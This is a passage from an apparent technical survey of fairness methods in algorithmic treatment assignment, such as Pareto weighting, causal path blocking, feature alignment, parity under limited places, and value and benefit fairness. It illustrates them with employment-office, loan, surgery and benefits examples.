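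For a choice between treatment and no treatment, the welfare of group $s$ is its average gain,

$$W_s(\pi) = E\bigl[(Y^1 - Y^0)\,\pi(X,S) \mid S = s\bigr].$$

A rule is on the frontier if it maximises $\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_0$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let $\bar W_\alpha$ be the highest value that this weighted sum can reach. The problem then becomes

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \text{Unfairness}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha W_1(\pi) + (1-\alpha) W_0(\pi) \ge \bar W_\alpha \ \text{ for some } \alpha.$$

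Ordinary policy learning weights each group by its size, so a small minority has little influence on the rule. Viviano and Bradic instead choose the weight that leads to the fairest rule. They try about $\sqrt n$ evenly spaced weights (18 for 335 people) and find the highest weighted welfare for each. They then use an integer program to find the fairest rule among those that come close to at least one of these maxima.

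Unfairness can be defined in terms of treatments or outcomes. The options include the difference in treatment rates, the difference in welfare, and a measure of envy, which is present when members of one group would do better with the other group's features and treatments. If the difference in treatment rates is signed, a rule that treats the disadvantaged group more often than the other counts as fairer than one with equal rates, so an office that wants equality has to use the absolute difference. The rule may use the sensitive attribute unless the law forbids it, in which case the office removes rules that use it from $\Pi$ at the start.

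Putting welfare first can mean giving up action fairness completely. In the earlier example, women and men benefit from different courses. If the rule may use gender, the only one on the frontier assigns all women to one course and all men to the other, which a limit of $\tau = 0$ would forbid. Viviano and Bradic prove that the rule their method chooses is at least as fair as the best rule under a fairness limit, if that best rule is on the frontier. If it is off the frontier, it may be fairer than theirs, but one group could then have had more welfare without reducing the other's.

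"Action Fairness in Treatment Assignment by Aligning Features Across Groups" applied its method to 335 finalists for a North American entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates, 26% of them women. The outcome was whether a student worked in the start-up after the programme ended, and a rule could admit at most 150 people. The next table shows the expected percentage for each group, using features such as years to graduation, major and school rank.

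| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average outcome, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest average outcome, may not use gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| The same, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| On the frontier, smallest gap in treatment rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The third rule is worse for both groups than the first, which supports the warning about constraints. The harm comes from combining two restrictions. When the rule is not allowed to use gender, also requiring women to gain at least as much as men helps women at men's expense.

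The last row shows a weakness of the Pareto approach. Compared with the first rule, women gain 5.7 percentage points and men lose 6.4. Since three quarters of the finalists were men, the overall share who work in a start-up falls by about three points. A rule is on the frontier if no other permitted rule helps one group without hurting the other, but this does not limit how much one group can lose for the sake of equal rates. The figures are uncertain because the data include fewer than 90 women.

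### Blocking causal paths

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) limits the reasons for a gap between groups rather than its size. Its example is a child-abuse hotline that decides which families a caseworker should visit. Race should not affect the decision directly, but it may be acceptable for the decision to depend on behaviour that predicts abuse, even if that behaviour is associated with race. The office has to decide which of these links between race and the decision are fair, with help from lawyers, ethicists or the public.

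Suppose that 50% of male job seekers and 20% of female job seekers have programming experience. The office sends 80% of the men with experience and 40% of the men without it to a computer course. For women, the rates are 70% and 30%. Overall, 60% of men and 38% of women attend. If only 20% of men had experience, 48% of men would attend. Assuming these relationships are causal, 12 points of the 22-point gap come from experience and 10 are a direct effect of gender. An office that considers the effect of experience fair would remove only the 10 points.

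The general formula for the direct part, with $M$ for the permitted intermediate features such as experience, is

$$\sum_{x,m} \bigl\{E[D \mid s,m,x] - E[D \mid s',m,x]\bigr\}\; p(m \mid s', x)\; p(x).$$

Nabi and colleagues impose a similar condition on outcomes as well as treatments. They look for a distribution that has zero or nearly zero unfair effects and is as close as possible to the real one, then learn the rule for this "fair world".

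New people come from the real world, however, so the rule can't use their recorded group or intermediate features. It either averages over these features or replaces them with random draws from the fair distribution. In the example, the office could not consider a job seeker's own programming experience, even though it had judged that path to be fair.

This loss of information can lead to worse outcomes. In a simulation with two successive decisions and 5,000 people, the average outcome under the existing decisions was 4.82. Two standard methods without fairness conditions raised it to 7.22 and 7.62. Their fair versions raised it to 6.10 and 6.27, so the fairness conditions removed almost half of the improvement.

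The second test used ProPublica's records of 5,278 African American and Caucasian defendants. The decision was whether to detain a defendant before trial. Releasing someone who did not reoffend counted as +1, detaining anyone as −1, and releasing someone who reoffended as $-\theta$. With these values, an unrestricted rule detains people whose risk of reoffending exceeds $2/(1+\theta)$, which is 67% for $\theta = 2$ and 50% for $\theta = 3$.

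For most values of $\theta$, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in detention but did not close it. Nabi and colleagues treated the path through prior convictions as fair, and they note that blocking this path too would reduce the gap further. Someone who thinks biased policing inflated those convictions would want to block it.

Above all, the office must know the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others. If employers' discrimination influenced who gained programming experience, or if an unrecorded factor affects both experience and employment, the split into 10 and 12 points could be wrong or misleading. An analyst can check whether treatment rates are equal without the graph, by counting how many people in each group are treated.

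### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

The methods so far maximise an average or a weighted average of outcomes. An office may also care about how unequal the outcomes are. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2024), in *Regularizing Discrimination in Optimal Policy Learning with Distributional Targets*, allow other targets, such as the median or Gini welfare:

$$T(F) = E[Y] - \tfrac12 E\,|Y - Y'|,$$

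where $F$ is the distribution of outcomes and $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes of two randomly chosen people. If half of the job seekers work for 10 months and half for 20, the average is 15 but Gini welfare is only 12.5. An office with this target would prefer a rule under which everyone works for 14 months.

They combine the target with a penalty for discrimination:

$$(1-\lambda)\,T(F_\pi) - \lambda \max_s \text{dist}\bigl(F_{\pi,s},\, F_\pi\bigr).$$

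The second term compares the distribution of outcomes in each group with that in the whole population and counts only the largest difference. Discrimination against a small minority therefore counts as much as discrimination against a large one. The rule may not use the sensitive attribute, although the learning data must include it. The method penalises differences in outcomes rather than setting a limit on them, because a limit may be impossible to meet. There may be no assignment of courses that makes up for a large initial disadvantage, whereas an office can always equalise treatment rates by giving everyone the same course.

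In their worked example, one treatment is better for the 75% majority and another for the minority, and the rule has no features that distinguish the two groups. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.12, the best rule gives everyone the majority's treatment. Above that, it assigns the two treatments by a 50:50 lottery, which gives both groups the same distribution of outcomes but reduces Gini welfare by 24%. Both rules give each treatment to the two groups at equal rates, so both satisfy action fairness.

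Kock and Preinerstorfer suggest that the office choose the weight $\lambda$ by first deciding how much of the target it is willing to give up, then taking the largest value whose estimated loss stays within that limit.

They tested the method on two real datasets. The first came from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work quickly, with eight groups formed by gender and ethnicity. A weight of only 1/49 achieved most of the reduction in disparity and lowered Gini welfare by 0.0024, with outcomes measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher weights lowered welfare more but reduced disparity little further. The second was the entrepreneurship data, where a weight of 11/49 reduced the disparity to almost zero and lowered welfare by 0.0124.

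Both results illustrate the method more than they test it. The method estimates a separate distribution for every combination of features, group and treatment. The Pennsylvania data have more than 400 combinations with about 12 people each, and the entrepreneurship data have 144 with two or three students each. The reported disparities come from the same records that the method used to choose the rule, so they are probably too low.

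The student data also don't show what targeting Gini welfare adds over targeting the average outcome. When the outcome is yes or no and a share $p$ succeeds, Gini welfare equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises whenever the average $p$ rises. Without the penalty, both targets therefore select the same rule.

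## Alignment and constraints compared when places are limited

Every rule that uses only jointly aligned features treats the groups at equal rates, so it also meets a parity constraint, which requires exactly equal rates. A rule can meet a parity constraint without using aligned features, because the constraint fixes only how many members of each group get a place, while alignment also fixes which ones. Under alignment, if men in the lowest tenth of men's earnings get into a course, women in the lowest tenth of women's earnings must get in too. A constrained rule that may use gender can therefore match any aligned rule and sometimes do better, especially when places are scarce.

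### The same ranks or only the same rates

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. A course adds two months of employment for men in the lower half of men's earnings and for women in the upper half of women's earnings, and nothing for anyone else. The office has places for half of the job seekers.

Under a parity constraint, the office can give the places to the lower-earning men and the higher-earning women. Half of each group attends, and every participant gains two months, so the average gain across all job seekers is one month.

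A rule that uses aligned earnings depends only on a person's rank within their group. At every rank, the course helps one gender and not the other, so each place adds one month on average, whichever ranks the rule selects. With places for half of the job seekers, the average gain across all job seekers is only 0.5 months.

In general, let $b_s(r)$ be the gain of a person at rank $r$ in group $s$, $w_s$ the group's share of all job seekers, and $q$ the share of job seekers who can get a place. Alignment forces one set of ranks $R$ on all groups, while the constraint allows a separate set $R_s$ for each:

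$$\underbrace{\max_{|R|=q}\ \sum_s w_s \int_R b_s(r)\,dr}_{\text{aligned earnings}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_s w_s \max_{|R_s|=q} \int_{R_s} b_s(r)\,dr}_{\text{parity constraint}}.$$

The two sides are equal if the same ranks benefit most in every group, even if the size of the benefit differs. For example, if low earners gain most among both men and women, but the men gain four months and the women one, alignment does as well as the constraint. The earlier example with scores for ten job seekers had this pattern, so aligned earnings and a constrained rule that could use gender both reached 158 months.

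If the course harms nobody, at most half of the gain can be lost with two groups. The office can always select the ranks that suit the group with the larger total gain, which achieves at least half of the constrained rule's gain. With four groups, as in the Swiss study, the same argument guarantees only a quarter of that gain.

The loss in this example comes entirely from the limit on places. If there were places for everyone, an aligned rule would admit all job seekers and also gain one month per person. The Swiss study set no limit on places, so this kind of loss could not appear in its results.

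The office could avoid the loss and keep the feature just as independent of gender by reversing the women's ranks, so that the highest earner came first. A cut-off at the median would then gain the full month. Bearth and colleagues mention a result by Strack and Yang that ordinary alignment is the best independent version of a feature for a decision maker in a few special cases, but this example is not one of them. However, the office could only know to reverse the ranks from the estimated benefits of this one course, and the reversal might do harm for another course. Ordinary alignment loses some value but produces a dataset that suits any later rule.

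### Ranking by benefit within each group

Without a fairness requirement, an office with one useful course should admit the people with the largest positive estimated gains until the places run out. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) adds a lottery to break ties for the last places. *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (2025) points out that the usual rule without a limit, which treats everyone with a positive estimated gain, may exceed the quota.

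Under parity, the best rule does the same within each group. Let $b(x,s)$ be the estimated gain of a person with features $x$ in group $s$, and let $t_s$ be the gain that a share $q$ of the group reaches or exceeds. The office admits everyone with

$$b(x,s) \ge t_s.$$

The proof is that once the office fixes the number of places for each group, it can choose each group's participants separately, and the best choice is always the people with the largest gains. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to decide which users of a dating platform an AI agent should contact. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) credits earlier work on classification with the same result, that the best rules under parity have a separate threshold for each group.

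Suppose five men would gain 8, 7, 5, 4 and 4 months from a course and five women would gain 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The office has four places.

| Rule | Gains of men admitted | Gains of women admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gains overall | 8, 7, 5 | 6 | 26 |
| Largest gains within each group | 8, 7 | 6, 4 | 25 |

Parity loses one month because a woman who gains four months takes the place of a man who gains five. Leshchikova and colleagues show that this loss depends on the difference between the people at the margin of admission, not on the average difference between men and women, which is three months in men's favor.

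That difference was small in their data, a survey of 2,499 users. When the agents could contact a tenth of all users, choosing the most willing ones meant contacting women at 0.54 times the rate of men. Equalising the rates reduced the expected number of welcome contacts by 2.3%, compared with only 0.2% when the agents could contact half of all users. These figures reflect what people said they would accept, and the reductions may be quite different for job training.

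If two groups are equally large and the course harms nobody, ranking within groups keeps at least half of the highest possible total benefit, because the group that loses places keeps at least the better half of its selected members and the other group can only gain. The loss can be much larger when a small minority would get most of the benefit. For example, if only members of a group making up a tenth of job seekers could gain from a course, and the office had places for a tenth of all job seekers, parity would give nine in ten places to people who gain nothing.

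Ranking by benefit is also a form of alignment, but it aligns estimated gains instead of earnings. In the example with lower-earning men and higher-earning women, the people who benefit are at the top of both lists, so this rule gains the full month. Aligning earnings gives some places to people who gain nothing, ahead of others in their group who would gain two months. *Reranking individuals* (2024) argues that changing the order within a group makes sense only if the original estimates are biased within that group, but finds that many methods for reducing bias cause such changes.

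Such a rule is hard to explain, as is the Swiss rule that gave each person the course with the highest aligned score.

An office that can only recommend a course also has to decide which gain to rank by. In *Mind the Gap*, Angela Zhou (2023) multiplies the gain from attending by how much a recommendation raises the chance of attending. Ranking by this product favours people who respond readily, but others may respond weakly because of barriers such as transport or childcare. In a stylised example, leaving out the features that affected only the response reduced the gap in recommendation rates from 12.3 to 0.9 percentage points and lowered policy value by 1.4%.

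### If the office may not use the group

Ranking within groups requires the sensitive attribute when decisions are made. In the example with four places, a woman who would gain four months gets in and a man who would gain five does not. No single cut-off can produce this result, because any cut-off low enough to admit her also admits him. Leshchikova and colleagues point out that rescaling everyone's estimates with the same formula leaves the selection unchanged if the formula preserves their order.

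The office can still use the attribute only during learning, as with the constrained trees described earlier. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) notes that such methods may still be disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of their group.

This can happen because the rule may equalise the rates by favouring features that reveal the group. If most women and few men used to work part-time, the search could raise the women's rate by favouring former part-timers. Some women who worked full-time would then lose their places to men who worked part-time, even if the men would gain less from the course. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) found that neural networks trained to satisfy parity similarly separated the groups in their last layer, even though they were not given the attribute when making decisions. If the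 features reveal the group completely, such a rule can reproduce the separate thresholds. Otherwise it will usually have a lower policy value than those thresholds.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, accept a single cut-off because they consider separate ones unlawful in US employment and lending. They first find the cut-off $\tau_{\text{free}}$ that best balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups. They then compare it with $\tau(C)$, the lowest cut-off that the capacity $C$ allows, and use the stricter of the two:

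$$\tau^* = \max\bigl(\tau_{\text{free}},\ \tau(C)\bigr).$$

The rule was tested on income, re-arrest and diabetes records, with places for 25% of people. This limit determined the cut-off in 80.8% of 9,000 settings. In those settings, giving more weight to equality could not bring the groups closer together, because the cut-off could only be made stricter, which would have left places empty. On the re-arrest data, the rule identified 41% of the people who were later re-arrested, but this share differed between racial groups by 32 percentage points.

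Singh and colleagues also report that a parity rule identified only 7.5% of those people, and conclude that fairness rules that ignore capacity lose most of their usefulness when places are tightly limited. The comparison is misleading because their parity rule selected only 8% of people when there was room for 25%, and fewer than 1% on the diabetes data. Ranking people within each group would have filled every place.

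### When one group is harder to predict

Limited places can also go mostly to the group whose benefits are easier to predict. Suppose a course would help 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women find a job. The records identify 20 men who each have an 80% chance of being helped, while the other 80 men each have a 5% chance. The records don't help predict which women would benefit, so each woman has a 20% chance. With 20 places, the rule that is expected to help the most people admits only men.

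Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study several alternatives in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. Max-min fairness makes the result for the worse-off group as good as possible. Equal opportunity, in another sense of the phrase, gives people who would benefit the same chance of a place, whichever group they belong to. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' results, weighted by group size.

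| Goal | Places for men | Places for women | Expected number helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Equal rates, ranked within groups | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Max-min fairness or equal opportunity | 4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Max-min fairness and equal opportunity coincide here because the course would help the same share of each group. Both goals give most places to the women, about whom the office knows least. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, when these shares are equal, both goals generally give the less predictable group at least as high a rate as the other group. They also show that the loss compared with the highest total has no upper bound.

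Proportional fairness keeps at least half of the highest total when there are two groups of equal size. A milder form of equal opportunity compares each group's result with the best it could achieve if it received every place. In the example, those maximums are 16 for men and 4 for women. Giving each group ten places would let both reach half of their maximum. With $m$ groups, this version of equal opportunity keeps at least $1/m$ of the highest total.

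Leshchikova and colleagues show that, with a single cut-off and few places, raw estimates give the group with noisier data too many places because chance lifts more of its members over the cut-off. Estimates pulled towards the group's average to allow for the noise give it too few. Separate thresholds can restore the intended rates, but they don't help the office identify which members of the group would benefit most.

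### Parity only among the top-ranked

If only the highest-ranked applicants get a place, an office may not need equal distributions further down the list. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, align predictions only above a threshold $\alpha$. Let $t$ be a person's rank within their group, $p$ the share of each group that should remain at or below the threshold, and $Q_s(t)$ the original prediction at that rank in group $s$. The new prediction is

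$$\begin{cases} \min\{\alpha,\ Q_s(t)\} & \text{if } t \le p,\\[2pt] \max\{\alpha,\ \sum_{s'} w_{s'} Q_{s'}(t)\} & \text{if } t > p. \end{cases}$$

People in the lower part keep their own prediction, capped at $\alpha$. People in the upper part get the average of the groups' predictions at their rank.

For the five men and five women with four places, let $\alpha = 5$ and $p = 0.6$. The top man and the top woman both get a predicted gain of 7 months, and the second-ranked man and woman both get 5.5. The remaining men keep their values of 5, 4 and 4, and the remaining women keep 1, 1 and 1. The total squared change is 6.5, compared with 23.5 if the office averaged the predictions at every rank.

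Both versions admit the same four people, since neither changes the order within a group. The partial version doesn't improve the allocation of a fixed number of places, but it leaves the other predictions more accurate. Rates also stay equal if the office later loses places and raises the cut-off, but if it gains places, the next ones go to men.

Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method on law school grades, crime rates and house prices. Its prediction errors were between those of an unadjusted model and a fully aligned one, depending on the threshold. Like full alignment, the method needs each person's group at the time of prediction. An office could not easily restrict the alignment of age or earnings this way, because it does not know which ages or earnings will lead to a place until it has learned the rule.

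### Choosing between the approaches

A constrained search can easily include a limit on places. *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (2020) uses linear programming to find the best share of people to treat in each part of a tree, with one limit on the total number treated and another on the gap between groups.

The standard tree search on aligned features can't include such a limit, for the same reason it can't include a limit on group rates. An office could instead subtract the same penalty from everyone's score for the scarce course and raise the penalty until the tree assigns few enough people to it. But with a short tree, a small increase in the penalty might change the number of people assigned from far too many to far too few.

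No published study appears to compare feature alignment with a constraint on the rule using the same allocation data. Chen and colleagues came closest when they compared FairITR with FairPol, but they did not limit the number of places. The comparison below therefore combines mathematical results with evidence from separate experiments.

| | Feature alignment | Constraint on the rule |
|---|---|---|
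| Guarantee | Equal rates for every rule if the features are jointly independent of the group; no guarantee if the office aligns several features separately | A limit on the gap for one rule, exact only in the records used for the search |
| Loss of value | Small if the same ranks benefit in every group, otherwise potentially large | Never more than with full alignment, if the rule may use the group and take any form |
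| Control of tolerance | Indirect, through the weight on the aligned values | Direct with an exact limit, indirect with a penalty or an adversary |
| Reuse of the data for other rules | Yes | No, each new rule needs its own constrained search |
| Readability | Short trees with separate thresholds for each group and some lotteries | Short trees are possible, but neural networks are not readable |
| Capacity limits | Require a change to the tree search | One more condition in the search |
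| Use of the sensitive attribute | During learning and for every new person | During learning, and for new people only if the rule uses it |

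## What equal treatment rates leave unequal

Feature alignment and parity constraints both aim to give every group the same chance of a treatment. But groups treated at equal rates may still benefit very differently, and equal rates do not correct unfairness already in the data. Equal assignment rates may also not lead to equal attendance, because caseworkers and job seekers decide who attends a course.

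### How well each group does

Value fairness, also known as outcome fairness, means that groups do similarly well under a rule, whatever treatments they receive. Let $V_s(\pi)$ be the average outcome in group $s$ when every member gets the treatment that the rule $\pi$ assigns. Frauen and colleagues define two versions:

- **Envy-free fairness** limits the gap between any two groups: $|V_s(\pi) - V_{s'}(\pi)| \le \alpha$.
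- **Max-min fairness**, introduced in the previous section, maximises the result of the worst-off group: $\max_\pi \min_s V_s(\pi)$.

Either can conflict with equal rates. In the earlier example, women average 18 months in work after the vocational course and 15 after the computer course, while men average 14 and 17. If everyone takes the computer course, the rates are equal, but women average two months less in work than men. If all the women take the vocational course and all the men take the computer course, the gap shrinks to one month. That rule is also max-min fair, since no rule can raise the men's average above 17 months.

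Frauen and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. When a rule may use the sensitive attribute and take any form, the rule with the highest overall value is also max-min fair, because it already gives each group its best treatments. Max-min fairness therefore changes the result only if another constraint forces a trade-off between groups, such as a shortage of places or a requirement of equal rates.

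The paper's simulation of loan applicants shows how much a group can lose from equal treatment rates. Judging from the overall averages, the larger group made up about 70% of applicants.

| Rule | Everyone | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Ideal action-fair rule | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| FairPol, action fair and envy-free | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.32 to 0.61 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
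| FairPol, action fair and max-min fair | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The ideal action-fair rule, which knows the true effects of a loan, removed almost all of the smaller group's value and left the larger group's unchanged. Adding max-min fairness restored the smaller group's value to 0.73 but halved the larger group's. Neither group gained compared with the unrestricted rule. Frauen and colleagues write that their max-min rule improved on the unrestricted rule for the worst-off group, but the figures do not show this and their proof rules it out.

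In the student loan example from the same paper, the unrestricted rule gives both groups an average outcome of 1, so it is already perfectly value fair. Requiring equal treatment rates lowers women's average to 0. To satisfy both kinds of fairness, the lender has to give loans to a random third of the students with high grades, which lowers both groups' average to two thirds.

In the Oregon health insurance data, value fairness made little difference. Men had the lower policy value, at 0.093 under the action-fair rule. The max-min rule raised it to 0.100, a gain smaller than the reported margin of error of 0.011.

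### Rules that are fair in treatments and outcomes

Bian and colleagues ask when a single rule can be fair in both treatments and outcomes, which they call double fairness. For treatments, they use the equal-opportunity condition described earlier. For outcomes, they require people with the same features to do equally well on average, whatever their group. The outcome used to judge fairness can differ from the one the decision maker maximises. For example, an insurer could maximise revenue but judge fairness by comparing the welfare of its male and female customers.

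Let $f(s,x,a)$ be the expected outcome of people in group $s$ with features $x$ under treatment $a$. With two treatments, a doubly fair rule exists if and only if, for every $x$,

$$\bigl[f(1,x,1)-f(0,x,1)\bigr]\,\bigl[f(1,x,0)-f(0,x,0)\bigr] \le 0.$$

The condition means that neither group may do better under both treatments. The two-course example meets it, because women do four months better than men after the vocational course and two months worse after the computer course. If an office sends a share $p$ of each group to the vocational course, the gap is $4p - 2(1-p)$ months, which is zero when $p = 1/3$. Both groups then average 16 months.

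The lottery is the only doubly fair rule in the example, but it is worse for both groups. Separate courses would give women 18 months and men 17, so an office that chose the lottery would give up two months per woman and one per man for equality.

If one group does better after both courses, the office can equalise outcomes only by treating similar people differently. Suppose men average 17 months after the computer course and 13 after the vocational course, while women average 15 and 12. If the office sends every woman to the computer course and splits the men evenly between the two courses by lottery, both groups average 15 months. This works because a lottery can give a group any average within its range, and the men's range of 13 to 17 overlaps with the women's range of 12 to 15. If the ranges did not overlap, no assignment could close the gap.

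When no doubly fair rule exists, Bian and colleagues look for rules that cannot become fairer in one respect without becoming less fair in the other. They then choose the one with the highest policy value. The following table shows their results on two datasets. Unfairness is the average squared difference between the groups in either the probability of treatment or the outcome, so zero is best.

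| Rule | Insurance: value | Treatment unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Treatment unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair treatments only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Double fairness method | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

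The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian motor policies. The decision is whether to classify a customer as low or high risk, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Treating men and women with the same features alike removed about two thirds of the outcome unfairness, and the double fairness method removed 84%. The double fairness method gives up 0.78 of the 0.96 points between the best and worst values in the table, although Bian and colleagues say it does not compromise revenue. The data contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them and adjusted them for gender. The original disparity therefore partly reflects their own assumptions.

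The training data cover the 335 finalists for the entrepreneurship programme described earlier, and a rule's value is the share who go on to work in a start-up. The best unrestricted rule admitted everyone, which is perfectly action fair. Bian and colleagues therefore limited admissions to 179, the number the programme had admitted. With that limit, the highest-value rule was very unequal.

The method kept almost all of the value in this test, but it did not find one of the fairest rules. The rule with fair treatments only was better on both measures of fairness. This is probably because the method's slack term admits rules that come close to the fairest ones. Under the paper's formula for the insurance data, the slack for 335 people would be about 0.26, which is larger than most of the differences the method is supposed to detect.

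Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, set a more modest goal, because a decision maker often can't remove a gap that has other causes. They split the expected outcome into three parts:

$$E[Y \mid a,s,x] = f(s,x) + g(a,s,x) + h(a,x).$$

The action $a$ can't change the first part, and the third is the same for all groups. Their first constraint therefore equalises only the middle part, where the effect of the action depends on the group. Their second constraint requires a new rule to improve on the old one equally for every group. If men worked for 14 months under the old rule and women for 12, a new rule that adds two months for both satisfies this constraint on average, but the original gap remains. They recommend the second constraint when the existing gap is legitimate or the available actions can't do much about it.

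An office can also choose an objective that favours more equal outcomes without comparing groups. Suppose a course has one place left, which would raise either one person's expected time in work from 16 to 25 months or another's from 4 to 10. Maximising total months favours the first person, who gains nine. Maximising the sum of the square roots of months favours the second, because $\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{4}$ is larger than $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}$. Zezulka and Genin cite Körtner and Bach's *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (2023) as an inspiration for work of this kind, which would search directly for the best distribution of outcomes instead of first predicting who is at risk.

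### Equal treatment for equal benefit

A rival principle accepts unequal rates if the groups would benefit unequally. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, call it benefit fairness. Let $\Delta$ be the expected gain from treatment, given everything the decision maker knows about a person. People with the same expected gain must have the same chance of treatment in every group:

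$$P(D^\pi = 1 \mid \Delta = \delta, S = 0) = P(D^\pi = 1 \mid \Delta = \delta, S = 1) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

The rule with the highest total gain fills the places in order of expected gain. It satisfies benefit fairness if the decision maker draws lots within each group among people tied for the last places. Requiring benefit fairness therefore does not reduce policy value.

In the paper's example, surgeons choose which cancer patients to operate on. Half of the patients are men. Surgery raises the chance of surviving for two years by $w/3$, where $w$ is the severity of the illness on a scale from 0 to 1. Men and women with the same severity benefit equally, but the men are more severely ill on average. The surgeons have capacity for half of the patients and operate on everyone whose severity exceeds 0.5. They treat 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

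Under the example's formulas, the benefit-fair rule would save about 125 lives among 1,000 patients. Operating on the most severely ill half of each sex would save about 116. Equal treatment rates would therefore lead to about nine more deaths, because some men would lose their operation to women who need it less.

One might instead want equal treatment rates among patients whom surgery would save. The benefit-fair rule treats seven eighths of such men but only half of such women. However, Plecko and Bareinboim show that even with unlimited data, one generally could not determine how many people in each group surgery would save, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

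The difference in benefit can itself be unfair. In the example, women attend regular screening, so doctors find their cancers earlier. If the surgeons consider the resulting difference unfair, they can replace each woman's severity with the severity of the man at the same rank. This is feature alignment with the men's distribution as the target, and it equalises the surgery rates. As a compromise, they can cap the gap at 20 percentage points, which would mean operating on about 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

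The correction is hard to justify here because the women really are less ill. It would make sense if doctors had underestimated how ill the women were. The choice between alignment and benefit fairness therefore depends, like the dispute about past earnings, on whether the recorded difference is real and whether it should count.

### Unfair rankings within a group

Alignment can correct a feature that understates a whole group, but it preserves the order within each group. Suppose the woman who earned 25 thousand francs in the example of the ten job seekers has the skills for a job paying 45 thousand, but her employer paid her less because she is a mother. She ranks second from the bottom among the five women, so her aligned earnings are 30 thousand. With a cut-off of 35 thousand, she goes to vocational training.

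With fair pay she would have ranked fourth, with aligned earnings of 53.75 thousand, and would have taken the computer course. The woman who earned 30 thousand would have gone to vocational training in her place. Either way, the office sends two of the five women and two of the five men to vocational training. Cramér's V is zero in both cases, so no test of action fairness would detect the problem.

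The office could list motherhood as a sensitive attribute and align earnings separately for mothers and other women. But it can do this only for disadvantages that it knows about and records, and each added attribute makes the groups smaller. In the Swiss study, only about 300 people in the data used to estimate outcomes had taken the computer course, an average of 75 in each of the four groups. Two more yes/no attributes would cut the average to about 19, too few to estimate reliably how the course affects people of different ages and earnings.

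Even without such fine divisions, predictions can be worse for some groups than for others. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) used German administrative records to test models that predict long-term unemployment. The models performed well on average but could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable subgroups.

### What counts as a course that works

Scores are based on how earlier participants fared in the labour market as it was. Suppose a computer course teaches men and women equally well and would add four months of work for everyone if employers hired fairly. Because employers turn down many of the women who complete it, the course adds only two months for women. A vocational course adds two and a half months for everyone. The scores then favour the computer course for men and the vocational course for women, although the women's abilities don't explain the difference.

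Aligning the scores would give both groups an average of three months for the computer course, so the rule would assign everyone to it. Each woman would lose half a month of expected work while the discrimination continued. She might still gain if the course led to better pay, or if employers changed their behaviour once more women had the qualification, but the scores measure neither.

The office therefore has to choose between adapting to discrimination and asking women to make a sacrifice to challenge it. Equal treatment rates determine how many women take the course, but an evaluation based on the original scores would still show a loss, with the average gain falling from 3.25 to 3 months. An office that relied on policy value alone would conclude that fairness had made its courses less effective, when employers' discrimination had caused the drop.

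### Recommendations are not treatments

An employment office's algorithm usually makes recommendations, which a caseworker can override and a job seeker can decline. Suppose the office recommends a course to 40% of men and 40% of women. Of those recommended, suppose 80% of the men attend but only 50% of the women, perhaps because the course offers no childcare. Then 32% of all men and 20% of all women take part. To raise women's participation to 32%, the office would have to recommend the course to 64% of women or remove the obstacle.

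Zhou argues that fairness should therefore apply to take-up, meaning who actually receives the treatment. Let $T(\pi)$ indicate whether a person takes the treatment when the office makes recommendations according to $\pi$. The office solves

$$\max_\pi\; E[Y(\pi)] - \lambda\,\bigl|E[T(\pi)\mid S=1] - E[T(\pi)\mid S=0]\bigr|$$

subject to a limit on how many people it can contact. The approach assumes that people and caseworkers will respond to recommendations in the same way after the rule changes. Zhou considers it best suited to small changes in an existing system for this reason.

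Zhou applied the idea to a randomised trial in San Francisco, in which recipients of food assistance received text messages about an interview they had to complete to keep their benefits. The message was the recommendation, the interview was the treatment, and the outcome was benefits in the following year.

Among white recipients, those who stood to gain most from the interview also tended to respond most to a reminder, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Among other recipients, the correlation was only 0.45. When Zhou simulated sending reminders to the people expected to gain most from them, those selected from the two groups would have benefited about equally from the interview. They differed mainly in how they responded to the message, with white recipients responding more strongly. Zhou mentions language barriers as a possible reason and suggests better outreach, which a local office can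 change more easily than the benefit itself.

An audit of the recommendations alone would miss such a gap. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, instead examines the whole process.

### Austria's profiling system

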